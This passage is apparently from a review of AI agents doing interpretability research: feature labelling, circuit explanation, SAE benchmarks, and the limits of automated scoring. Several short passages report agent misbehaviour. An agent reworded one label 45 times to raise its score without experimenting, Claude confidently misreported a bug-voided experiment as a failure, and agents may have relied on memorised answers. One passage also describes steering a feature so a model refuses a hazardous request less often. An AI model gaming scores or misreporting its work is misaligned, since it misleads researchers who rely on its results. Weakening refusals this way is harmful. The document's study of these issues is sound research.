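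Agents also differ in how often they test a good candidate they have found. Sonnet 5 found the reference feature in its searches but didn't test it in 21 of 60 runs, compared with 5 runs for Opus 5. In 27 runs, Opus 5 did test the reference feature but then submitted something else.

### Is the expert reference a fair yardstick?

The reference features would have an advantage on the steering score if they came from a public list of features known to steer well. Tan and colleagues say they took presets from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, where these existed, but they name only the one for cats. A single task out of 20 can move the average by at most 5 points, so the cat preset alone could not explain the 26-point steering gap.

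A bigger concern is that the other references were checked on the same texts used to score the agents. Candidates were found with twelve texts and checked on twenty more, and those twenty were then used for scoring, so the references had in effect been chosen for doing well on them. Feature 41424 has a perfect Activation score for Portuguese, although it responded strongly to Sol's English text about the language. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 measured the feature's response as 45.58 on a French passage about Brazil and 10.02 on a Portuguese one. With different control texts, the feature could have received a much lower Activation score.

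The steering comparison is also limited because the agents' only tool measured activations, so they could not try steering with a feature before submitting it. Their low steering scores therefore show that a feature's responses to text are a poor guide to its effect on the output, but not how well agents would choose features if they could test that effect.

The reference also isn't the best available answer in every task. For property listings, two features that agents submitted scored 90.0 and 94.4 on steering, against 39.4 for the reference. Those scores also overstate the agents' success, because the steered text was broken or repetitive in 32.5 per cent of cases for one feature and 52.5 per cent for the other, and the formula doesn't penalise that. Leaving out Rank, which compares every feature with the reference, reduces the overall gap between Kimi K3 and the reference from about 20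 points to about 17. The agents are probably worse than a careful expert at this task, but the benchmark can't be used to determine by how much.

### Revising a label

Feature labels written in a single pass tend to be too broad and to miss when a feature has several meanings, according to *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025). The usual remedy is to test and revise the label repeatedly. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, an agent forms a hypothesis about a feature, writes new texts to test it, reads the activations and revises the hypothesis. On features that are hard to interpret, this gave 7.7 per cent greater accuracy than existing methods in predicting activations. The researchers could not interpret one feature until the agent worked out that it responds to conceptual parallelism. They concluded that some features considered uninterpretable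 may just need more than one attempt at an explanation. *SAGE* (2025) also uses repeated tests, in which it compares several explanations of each feature.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's loop has the most detailed scoring, with seven measures. For some, a language model is given only the label and predicts which texts activate the feature. Others compare the feature's activations on texts that should trigger it with its activations on texts that should not. The agent ranks its candidate labels on each measure and averages the ranks. It stops when the top label has stayed the same for several rounds and new control texts reveal no further exceptions. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both.

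The round-by-round results add to the doubts about rewriting, because they don't show that it usually improves a label. If the original label and its four rewrites were equally good, each would win for about 20 per cent of features. With Gemini 2.5 Pro at layer 17, the original won for 20.5 per cent and the successive rewrites for 24.5, 17.5, 17.5 and 20.0 per cent, which is close to chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original won for 34 to 39 per cent, more often than any single rewrite. Only Claude 4 Sonnet showed a steady rise, from 16.7 per cent for the original to 23.3 per cent for the last rewrite, and that result covers only 60 features. The measures that guided the rewriting also determined the winner, which gives the rewritten labels a further advantage.

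Their system also has a discovery loop for users who don't know which feature to look at. The user supplies texts in groups, such as several languages. For each feature, the system tests whether activations are higher in one group than in the rest, corrects for multiple comparisons and drops differences too small to matter. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps 0.2 to 4 per cent of them. The remaining features respond more to their own category than to random texts, but the system selected them for roughly that difference. A small intervention gives better evidence. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando asked for a feature related to explosives and pushed the model in the opposite direction. The model became less likely to refuse a hazardous request, but it still answered harmless questions normally and refused an unrelated illicit one.

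### Explaining a circuit

A circuit is harder to explain than a feature because its parts depend on one another. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small networks with known circuits. A compiler built each network from a short program, and further training made its weights look more like those of an ordinary model. One program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. One part of that network marks each x, and another averages the marks.

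The agent, called HyVE, tests one part at a time. It writes code to observe the part, states a hypothesis about its role, and then writes code to intervene on the part and check whether the output changes as predicted. If the prediction fails, it tries another hypothesis, up to three in all. If none succeeds, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

With the best of four language models, the agent assigned 79 per cent of the 163 parts to the correct category out of five. Always choosing the most common category would have been correct for 44 per cent. The agent described the overall task correctly for up to 83 per cent of circuits. Its descriptions of individual parts were less accurate, averaging at most 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 means partially correct and 1 means correct.

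Khan and colleagues traced most of the failures to the testing stage. In a sample of 17 parts, the hypotheses from the three strongest models nearly always followed from the agent's observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52 per cent of its code runs worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 93 per cent of its code without errors but designed weaker tests. In a network that detects spam, an agent guessed that one part combined information from earlier words, then planned to disable a neuron in that part and see whether performance dropped. A drop would show that the part matters, as any part of the circuit does, but would not test the claim about earlier words.

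An agent can explain a circuit correctly without testing its explanation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE described 75 per cent of tasks correctly, and 65 per cent when its testing stage was removed. Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, with the same model on 31 of the circuits. It identified 76.7 per cent of the tasks, the same share as HyVE, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural evidence can be enough for agents, and that some current tools for looking inside a model, such as activation oracles, do not clearly help them.

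Results on small networks may not carry over to large ones. Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight parts correctly and two partially. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the small networks, got one right, two partially right and seven wrong. It often mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for one that caused it. Ten parts of one circuit are too few to rank the models, but they show that a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee sound causal reasoning elsewhere.

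### When a better explanation scores worse

Researchers know the right answers for the small networks because they wrote the programs, but nobody knows them for SAE features. The usual score therefore measures how well a label predicts activations. In a project for the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne studied what this score rewards, starting with Delphi, a widely used labelling tool from the research group EleutherAI. Delphi prompts a language model to describe a feature from texts that activate it. It then scores the description by how well a model can use it to predict which sentences activate the feature (detection) and which words do (fuzzing).

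Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features in one layer's dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, against criteria such as covering most activations, drawing clear boundaries and being short. Nineteen labels, or 38 per cent, failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, three were unclear or too long, and two were factually wrong, including one that read "short substrings" for a feature that responds to word fragments ending in "u". The remaining seven described the inputs of features that are better explained by what they make the model write next. Delphi doesn't look at the output, so rewording these labels would not have helped. With only 50 features, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 26 and 52 per cent. Parkhamchuk and Payne also set the criteria they applied.

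They then gave an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 a tool for each kind of failure, so it could write counterexamples, sample weak activations and steer the model. They also asked human interpretability researchers to explain features with similar tools. The table shows the scores on 27 features. The third measure compares the label's wording with the texts.

| | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
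|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

Individual cases suggest that an explanation can add information about a feature and still score lower on detection. The table's scores therefore may not mean that the agent's extra work achieved nothing or that experts are bad at explaining features. Delphi described one feature as "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5 per cent on detection. The human explanation added that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59 per cent. For another feature, the human explanation was that it anticipates a next word related to applications, which scored 55 per cent. Delphi's description of the same feature's inputs scored 85.5 per cent.

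Parkhamchuk and Payne offer an explanation. A feature's strongest activations often follow a clean pattern, but more than 98 per cent of its activations are weaker and much noisier. People who investigate carefully add qualifications to their descriptions to cover the noisy activations, and the scoring language model has trouble applying them. The score therefore measures how easily a language model can use a description, which only partly reflects whether the description is true. It also leaves out the feature's effect on the output.

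An agent that works towards such a score tries to raise the score instead of testing the explanation. The agent in this study spent 45 attempts rewording a single explanation to gain two per cent, without running any new experiments. It rarely used the steering tool, because steering results don't raise the score. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

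None of this proves that the human explanations were right. The experts wrote them to meet the study's criteria, and a reader who doubts those criteria could object that an explanation explains little if nobody can use it to predict activations. In a stronger test, people would use each label to predict the effect of steering the feature, without knowing who wrote the label.

The features themselves may also lower the scores. The best of the three methods averaged 91.6 per cent on features where a single word accounted for at least half of the activation, but 76.7 per cent on features where no word accounted for even a tenth. Each group had only five features, and Parkhamchuk and Payne call this weak evidence that muddled features limit the score. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* concludes more optimistically that hard features can be explained through repeated testing. Both conclusions could be right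 if repeated testing improves explanations of hard features but never makes them as good as those of easy ones. An agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) addresses the neglect of outputs by describing both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output, then testing that effect in the contexts where the feature is active.

### Checking agents against published answers

Another way to grade an agent is to have it repeat a study that humans have published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* did this for six circuit analyses and found several problems with the approach.

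The human answers used to grade agents can be doubtful. An earlier paper had described one attention head in the language model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the researchers checked the head on 150 other texts. The previous word got the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent graded against the earlier paper's label would have lost marks for correctly questioning it.

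The agent may also have memorised the answer. One of the six analyses concerns a well-known GPT-2 circuit that identifies who receives something, as in "John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, about this circuit, it listed individual attention heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5, which graded the answers, also showed signs of having memorised it. To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled share passed 70 per cent, then fell sharply. The fall shows that the agent did use the evidence. Its steady accuracy before then could mean that it used memory to make up for the missing evidence or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

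Grading only the final answer also fails to assess how the agent reached it. The agent made about 14 tool calls for each part it explained and wrote new prompts to test its ideas, but overall it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one go. Claude Code succeeded without interventions, and a grade on its final answer alone would not show that.

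The researchers propose a check that needs no human answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The size of the change gives a distance between every pair of heads, and one can then ask whether the agent has grouped similar heads together. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the heads in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group:

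$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A good grouping has an average $s$ near 1, and a negative value means that heads are closer to another group than to their own. In the five analyses where the researchers tried this, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the published human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent does better than chance, but even the human groups are not very distinct. The method also tests only the groups, so an agent could sort the heads correctly and still describe every group wrongly.

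### Why many rejections will be wrong

Suppose that an agent checks 1,000 units, that 10 per cent of them are bad, and that the agent judges good and bad units correctly 90 per cent of the time. It rejects 90 of the 100 bad units. It also rejects 90 of the 900 sound ones. Half of the units it rejects are therefore sound:

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

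The result depends heavily on how common bad units are. The table varies only the share of bad units and keeps the agent's accuracy at 90 per cent. Its last row uses the 38 per cent failure rate that Parkhamchuk and Payne found for labels.

| Share of units that are bad | Rejected, out of 1,000 | Share of rejected units that are sound | Share of accepted units that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 92% | 0.1% |
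| 10% | 180 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 38% | 404 | 15% | 6.4% |

The 90 per cent accuracy is an assumption and may be too high, since the best model in Khan and colleagues' study chose the correct category out of five for 79 per cent of parts.

When bad units are uncommon, human checkers should start with the rejections. In the 10 per cent case, about half of the rejections are mistakes they can correct, while only about one in 82 accepted units is bad. Even so, a large dictionary produces too many rejections to check them all. With 131,072 features, the agent would reject about 23,600, which would take one person about two years to check at ten minutes each. Checking a random sample of 100 rejections takes about 17 hours and gives the share of mistakes to within about ten percentage points. Running the agent on the whole dictionary is cheap by comparison, at between about 51,000 and 223,000 dollars,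 based on the 0.39 to 1.70 dollars per feature that Parkhamchuk and Payne paid.

A second test can do some of the checking. If its errors were independent of the first test's, 81 bad units and 9 sound ones out of the 180 rejected would fail again, so nine out of ten of the remaining rejections would be correct. But an agent that misreads a control once may misread it again, and two agents that use the same texts both miss whatever those texts leave out. A different kind of test, such as steering with a feature after measuring its activations, helps more than repeating the first one.

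The same arithmetic matters for anyone who counts rejections to judge a whole kind of unit. An agent that wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound units will reject 10 per cent of a dictionary in which nothing is wrong. If its error rates are known, one can correct the count. In the example the agent rejects 18 per cent of the units, and the corrected share of bad ones is

$$\frac{0.18 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.10$$

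To measure the agent's error rates, researchers have to run it on units whose status they already know, such as the parts of Khan and colleagues' small networks. They also have to mix some deliberately wrong descriptions with correct ones.

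## What happens when agents optimise a unit that humans have fixed?

Artificial data with known answers can be used to measure an agent's error rates, and it can also give the agent a score to raise. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (March 2026), David Chanin describes giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 such a score and leaving it to work overnight. Claude could change how an SAE finds features, but its results could not test whether activations are sums of features, because the task was built on that assumption.

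### A benchmark with the answers built in

To build the benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, replaced the language model with a random generator. It has 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a space of 768 dimensions, and it makes an artificial activation by adding up the few that are present:

$$x = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

$c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero if the feature is absent, and $b$ is a constant. About 34 features are present at a time. The generator reproduces several conditions that SAEs handle poorly. Some features are common and others rare, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds belong to family trees, in which a feature can be present only if its parent is, just as a golden retriever is always a dog. The feature directions also overlap, with an average cosine of about 0.15 between a feature and its nearest neighbour,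 where 0 would mean no overlap.

The main score, F1, treats each SAE feature as a detector for the built-in feature whose direction is closest to its own. Precision $P$ is the share of the detector's activations that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the built-in feature's appearances that it catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a feature appears 100 times and its detector activates 100 times, an F1 of 0.88 means 12 false alarms and 12 misses, and an F1 of 0.97 means three of each. Plain accuracy would hide this difference if the feature were rare, because even a detector that never activates is right 99.9 per cent of the time when the feature is present in one sample out of 1,000.

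Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 features. The Matryoshka SAE did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. During training, its first 128 features must reconstruct the activations on their own, and so must its first 512, its first 2,048 and all 4,096, which places general concepts among the earliest features. For comparison, they trained supervised probes, simple classifiers that learn from the correct answers, for the 4,096 most common features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974. An SAE never sees the correct answers, and Chanin had not thought one could match the probes.

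### From 0.88 to 0.97

A file called TASK.md described the task and listed ideas to try, and a loop repeatedly prompted Claude to follow the instructions in it. In each round, or sprint, Claude chose an idea, programmed it, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Training one SAE took about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. Chanin looked at what Claude was doing and occasionally added ideas to the file or removed them.

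By morning F1 had risen to 0.95, and within another day it reached 0.97. The average cosine between the SAE's directions and the matching built-in ones rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin estimates that an SAE with only 4,096 features can reach about 0.87 on this measure, so Claude closed about two thirds of the gap. Chanin lists five changes that produced these gains:

| Change | Where the idea came from |
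|---|---|
| Allow more active features early in training, then reduce the number | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Stop most levels of the Matryoshka SAE from influencing each other's training | An option in Chanin's code, which he hinted at in the task |
| Correct the SAE's first reading with one step of an older algorithm, LISTA | Claude |
| Give more weight to samples that the SAE reconstructs badly | Claude |
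| Keep sorting the features by how often they are active | Chanin |

Chanin says that LISTA contributed a few percentage points and the reweighting very little, but he doesn't say how much the other changes contributed. It is therefore unclear how far Claude would have got without his ideas and code. Claude's own two ideas came from papers it found online after Chanin told it to look at related fields.

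Claude also made the kinds of mistakes agents make when they test features. In one sprint, the experiment tested nothing because of a bug, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. It found the bug only after Chanin suggested checking whether the code was running. It also tended to keep building on its first successes and needed nudging to try something different.

### An algorithm from 2010

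*Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (2010) introduced LISTA, which speeds up an older procedure called ISTA. ISTA writes a list of numbers as a sum of a few directions from a known dictionary, each multiplied by a coefficient. It starts with a guess at the coefficients and subtracts the resulting sum from the original list. It then adjusts each coefficient according to how far the remainder points along that direction, sets small coefficients to zero and repeats. LISTA trains a neural network to approximate the same answer in a few steps.

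An ordinary SAE stops after the first guess. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out, it has the same form as LISTA with a single layer. Claude added one correction. Leaving out a constant, its version computes

$$p = Wx + b, \qquad z = \mathrm{top}_k(p)$$

$$p' = p + 0.3\, W\Big(x - \sum_i z_i d_i\Big), \qquad z' = \mathrm{top}_k(p')$$

where $\mathrm{top}_k$ keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.

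A small example shows why this helps. Suppose feature A is present with strength 1 and feature B with strength 0.4, and their directions are at right angles. Feature C is absent, but its direction has a cosine of 0.3 with both of theirs. The SAE can keep two features, and it uses the same directions to read the activation and to rebuild it.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
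| First reading | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Kept at first | 1.00 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Reading of the remainder | −0.13 | 0.27 | −0.30 |
| Corrected reading | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

C's reading includes 0.30 from A and 0.12 from B, which makes it slightly higher than B's, so an ordinary SAE would wrongly keep C instead of B. The remainder contains too much B and too little C. Adding 0.3 times the remainder's reading raises B above C, and the SAE now keeps A and B.

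Chanin found that SAEs with more than three rounds of correction, or with extra weights for each round, reconstructed the activations better but tracked the built-in features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had seen the same thing in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time and subtract each before picking the next. The more the directions overlapped, the better these SAEs reconstructed the data and the worse their features became, because the SAEs used accidental overlaps to reduce the error. Extra rounds of Claude's method may also have done badly for a simpler reason. In the code that Chanin printed, each round subtracts the new sum from the previous remainder instead of from the original activations, so a second round would subtract the same features twice. If the code that Claude ran did this too, the experiments with several rounds were not a fair test of LISTA.

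In a comment on the post, Bart Bussmann, one of the inventors of the Matryoshka SAE, reported that he had set a group of Claude agents the same task two weeks earlier. They had found a different method and reached an F1 of 0.989. Their method leaves training alone and removes doubtful features afterwards. For each active feature, it takes that feature out of the reconstruction and measures how much of the resulting gap points along the feature's direction:

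$$s_i = d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) + z_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2$$

The method sets $z_i$ to zero if $s_i$ falls below a threshold, because the other features then already account for what feature $i$ was supposed to explain. If an SAE in the example above had kept all three features at their first readings, the scores would be 0.87 for A, 0.27 for B and exactly 0 for C, so the method would remove C. On the benchmark, this step removed about a third of the active features.

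Bussmann's result also shows that the supervised probes weren't an upper limit on performance. Each probe applies a single linear rule to the activations, whereas both of the agents' methods take account of which other features are present when detecting a given one. The averages also may not cover the same features, since the probes' average is over the 4,096 most common ones and an SAE's is over whichever built-in features its own features match.

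### What a perfect score would show

Even an F1 of 1 on this benchmark would not be evidence that language models are made of features, because the data follow the formula that the method assumes. The same is true of the artificial shapes on which Fel and colleagues tested BSFs. If real networks were made of manifolds instead, the generator would still produce the same data and the agents would get the same scores.

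Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test". An SAE that can't find features in data that certainly contain them is unlikely to find them in a language model, so the benchmark can rule out bad designs. It can also help explain why SAEs do badly on language models. One possible reason is that the models don't represent concepts as directions. Since SAEs also did badly on data made entirely of directions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that the bottleneck is the SAEs and not the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions. That conclusion is too strong, because poor SAEs and a false hypothesis can both contribute to the same failure. But the result does show that failure on a language model was weak evidence against the hypothesis as long as SAEs also failed under ideal conditions.

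By improving SAEs, agents may make it easier to count a failure as evidence against features themselves, provided that the artificial data are realistic enough. If an SAE finds nearly all the features it should in artificial data but still does badly on a language model, defenders of features can't blame the SAE so easily. There is some evidence that the data are realistic, because the benchmark reproduced several known results from language models, such as the Matryoshka SAE's combination of good features and poor reconstruction. But the benchmark relies on guesses about how many features a language model has and how strongly they overlap.

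### Could the gains be noise?

A commenter who had worked on *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) objected that Claude had been improving its score on the same benchmark used to report the result. An agent can try far more ideas than a person, and some will score well by luck. In the commenter's work with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to improve programs, a large early gain had come from randomness. In a similar experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the last improvement was a change of random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training.

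Chanin agreed that a lot of this was probably happening in his experiment too. He thought the approach was worthwhile even if 90 per cent of the results were noise, as long as the rest contained a real insight.

How much could luck contribute? Suppose that all the variants an agent tries are equally good, and that their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.005. The best of them will look better than average by

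$$0.005 \times m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Equally good variants tried | $m_n$ | Apparent gain of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.0125 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.016 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.024 |

A single processor can train 72 SAEs in a day at 20 minutes each, so the row for 100 variants is about right for Chanin's experiment. A thousand would have taken two weeks. The overnight rise from 0.88 to 0.95 is more than five times what luck would produce with 100 variants, and nearly three times what it would produce with a million. Luck could account for more than half of the later rise from 0.95 to 0.97, and for the whole effect of a small change such as the reweighting. The gap of 0.019 between Chanin's result and Bussmann's is slightly more than luck would be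 expected to produce with 1,000 variants.

The assumed standard deviation is probably too high, so luck is an even less likely explanation for the main result. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each type of SAE with five seeds, the spread was mostly too small to see on their graphs. For luck to explain the overnight gain with 100 variants, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.028.

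Another kind of overfitting is more worrying, because repeating the training with new seeds would not reveal it. Claude always worked with the same artificial model, which had 16,384 directions and a fixed pattern of overlaps. Settings such as the factor of 0.3 may suit only that model. Chanin suspects this overfitting explains part of the success, and planned to build a set of artificial models with different properties.

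Researchers can also guard against lucky results when they set up the search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports training each type of probe with 100 seeds, choosing the best seed on one set of data and measuring it on another. Choosing a seed this way lowered the error on the second set by a median of only 0.003, while changing the type of probe lowered it by 0.039. The best seed on the second set was often much better than the chosen one, so choosing on that set would often have overstated the result. The older methods also got 100 attempts, which made the comparisons fair to them. By contrast, the Matryoshka SAE that scored 0.88 in Chanin's experiment had not been through a similar search.

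Newer systems for automated research include some of these precautions. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti et al., 2026) describes a system from Sakana AI that can draft its own research tasks. It then checks that the final evaluation uses different data from the search. After the search, it removes the winning program's innovations one at a time and can repeat each test with several seeds. Such tests would have shown how much each of Claude's five changes contributed. The system can also clear the agents' records at intervals so that earlier results don't bias later ideas. Chanin had suggested something similar to stop Claude from building on its first successes.

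### Tests on language models

Chanin's reply to the objection assumes that someone can later pick out the 10 per cent of ideas that work. For SAEs, that means testing the ideas on language models, where nobody knows the true features. In his own first tests, the LISTA correction seemed to break with the factor of 0.3, and with smaller factors he could not tell its effect from noise. He was almost certain that sorting features by frequency helped, but hadn't proved it. Bussmann had not tried his agents' method on a language model. As of October 2026, neither method seems to have a published success on language models.

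LISTA may have failed because Claude tuned it on a benchmark where the correct features were known. Too much correction improves the reconstruction but makes the features worse, and on the benchmark Claude could use F1 to tell when to stop. On a language model, a researcher who watched only the reconstruction error would not notice that the features were getting worse.

When the right answers aren't known, researchers usually use SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs trained on real activations. Chanin (2026) examined six of these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that most can't reliably separate similar SAEs. He trained four slightly different versions of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures distinguished the versions more clearly than chance would. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, which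 can improve while the features get worse. On nine other measures, a different version scored best with each seed.

Two of the tests, TPP and SCR, failed more basic checks. Both remove the SAE features most closely linked to a concept and measure the effect on a classifier. TPP gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained, at least when it removed 50 or more features. On artificial data, SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. In March, Chanin had complained that his results on language models contradicted each other, with TPP going up while SCR went down. He now advises against using either test.

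Chanin estimates that properly testing one change on language models can easily cost more than $1,000. At that rate, testing Claude's five changes separately would cost at least $5,000. On the artificial data, Claude could try dozens of ideas in a day on one processor. The most reliable test in Chanin's audit, which checks whether a few SAE features are enough to classify texts, uses 113 datasets, up from five in an older version. He recommends expanding the other tests in the same way, and in his earlier post he wondered whether Claude could do this.

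## Can testing at scale refute a kind of unit?

Better tests would help researchers tell a good SAE from a bad one, but they might still not show whether features are the right kind of unit. When an SAE does badly, the tester may have picked an unrepresentative feature, the training may have gone wrong, or the score may measure something else. A defender of features can accept any of these explanations and still believe that they are the right kind of unit. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem problem. An experiment tests a hypothesis together with the other assumptions behind the prediction, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is false, but not which one.

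Repeating the test doesn't solve this. Let $k$ be the probability, before any testing, that the kind is right, and let $t$ be the probability that everything else in the package is sound. Suppose the two are independent, and that the test usually succeeds if both hold and usually fails otherwise. A long run of failures rules out that both hold, but it can't separate the remaining cases, so the probability that the kind is right approaches

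$$\frac{k(1-t)}{1-kt}$$

If $k$ and $t$ are both 0.5 and each result has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading, the first failure lowers the probability from 50 to 36 per cent. All later failures together can't bring it below 33 per cent. With $t = 0.9$ the limit is 9 per cent, and with $t = 0.99$ it is 1 per cent. As long as every test shares the same doubtful assumptions, agents do more by resolving those doubts, for example with artificial data such as SynthSAEBench, than by collecting more failures.

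### How much does the feature hypothesis claim?

A kind can also be impossible to refute because its supporters haven't said how much of the network it covers. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) separates two claims that researchers often conflate. The weak claim is that networks use directions to represent some or many of the things they keep track of, and the strong claim is that they use directions for all or nearly all of them. Smith, who was working on SAEs at Google DeepMind, considers the weak claim well supported. But finding many features does little to establish the strong claim. The weak claim allows for exceptions, so failing to find a feature isn't evidence against it.

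The difference matters for safety because some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and check each one for danger, which works only if nothing dangerous lies outside the list. The plan also requires every direction to have a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Smith calls this the monosemanticity assumption and points out that it is independent of the strong claim. For example, a network might use one direction to count how often it has repeated some internal step, but nobody could work out that meaning from the texts that activate the direction.

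Smith doubts the monosemanticity assumption because it is unclear what a single meaning is. "Dog" could be one concept or a family of breeds. If a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape, a large enough SAE could instead learn nine features, one for each combination, which would be a worse description of the network. Meaning can also depend on context. In small Pythia models, Smith found features that, in one circuit, seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most suggested something narrower.

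Smith's case against the strong claim draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing it anywhere as a separate item. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It may prefer one move to another because its search found that the move leads to better positions. The preference must appear somewhere in the program, but the reason for it may exist only as the whole search. The example shows that such tacit knowledge is possible, but doesn't show that it is common in language models. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside one.

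In the comments, a reader suggested that existing techniques can't distinguish between the strong claim being false and its being true with features that humans don't understand. Smith agreed that the claim is difficult to test on its own, and thought its supporters should state a version that yields strong predictions. In 2024 he knew of no evidence, even in toy models, that a wide enough SAE settles on a fixed set of features, as the claim seems to imply. Weekdays, which share a small subspace, are already an awkward case for the strong claim, but exceptions can't refute a claim about "nearly all" concepts until someone specifies how many it allows.

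### Networks that have learned nothing

To remove one doubt from the package, researchers can check the score itself on a null model, a case with nothing to find. If SAEs score as well on a network that never learned anything, their high scores elsewhere are not evidence of learned concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

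| Version | Weights | Numbers that stand for each word |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, but the same each time the word occurs |
| Randomised except for words | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
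| Control | Trained | Random, and different each time the word occurs |

They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them. Their main score was fuzzing, the word-level test that Delphi also uses, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, the score curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed close to guessing. Most reconstruction measures also grouped the trained and randomised versions together, apart from the control. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored relatively low, which fits an earlier finding that the score separates trained from random single-layer models.

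Why would an SAE find anything in a random network? One possibility is that the structure comes from the language and not from the training. Suppose that the input to a layer is already a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ holds their strengths. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$, trained or not, gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The result is a sum of new directions with the same few strengths, so an SAE can still find them. In toy experiments, random layers even seemed to make their inputs easier to describe as such a sum. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

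The features support this explanation. Many features from random models respond to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers". One feature in layer 20 of a fully randomised model was active on "Stark" in all three of its printed examples, which included Starkville and Tony Stark. Its label describes nouns for individuals or entities that have authority over something, so an abstract label doesn't prove that a feature is abstract.

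To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation spreads over words:

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log p_w$$

Here $p_w$ is the share of the activation that falls on word $w$. With base-2 logarithms, $H = 0$ for a feature that responds to one word and $H = 3$ for one that responds equally to eight. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random ones. The control also had a high spread, but its features had poor descriptions. Only the trained models had a clear group of features that responded to many words and still matched their descriptions well.

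Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing beyond what random networks contain, and they note that an SAE might be faithfully describing the simple processing a random network does. They tested only one family of models on one collection of text. Karvonen and others had found that, with chess games instead of ordinary text, SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

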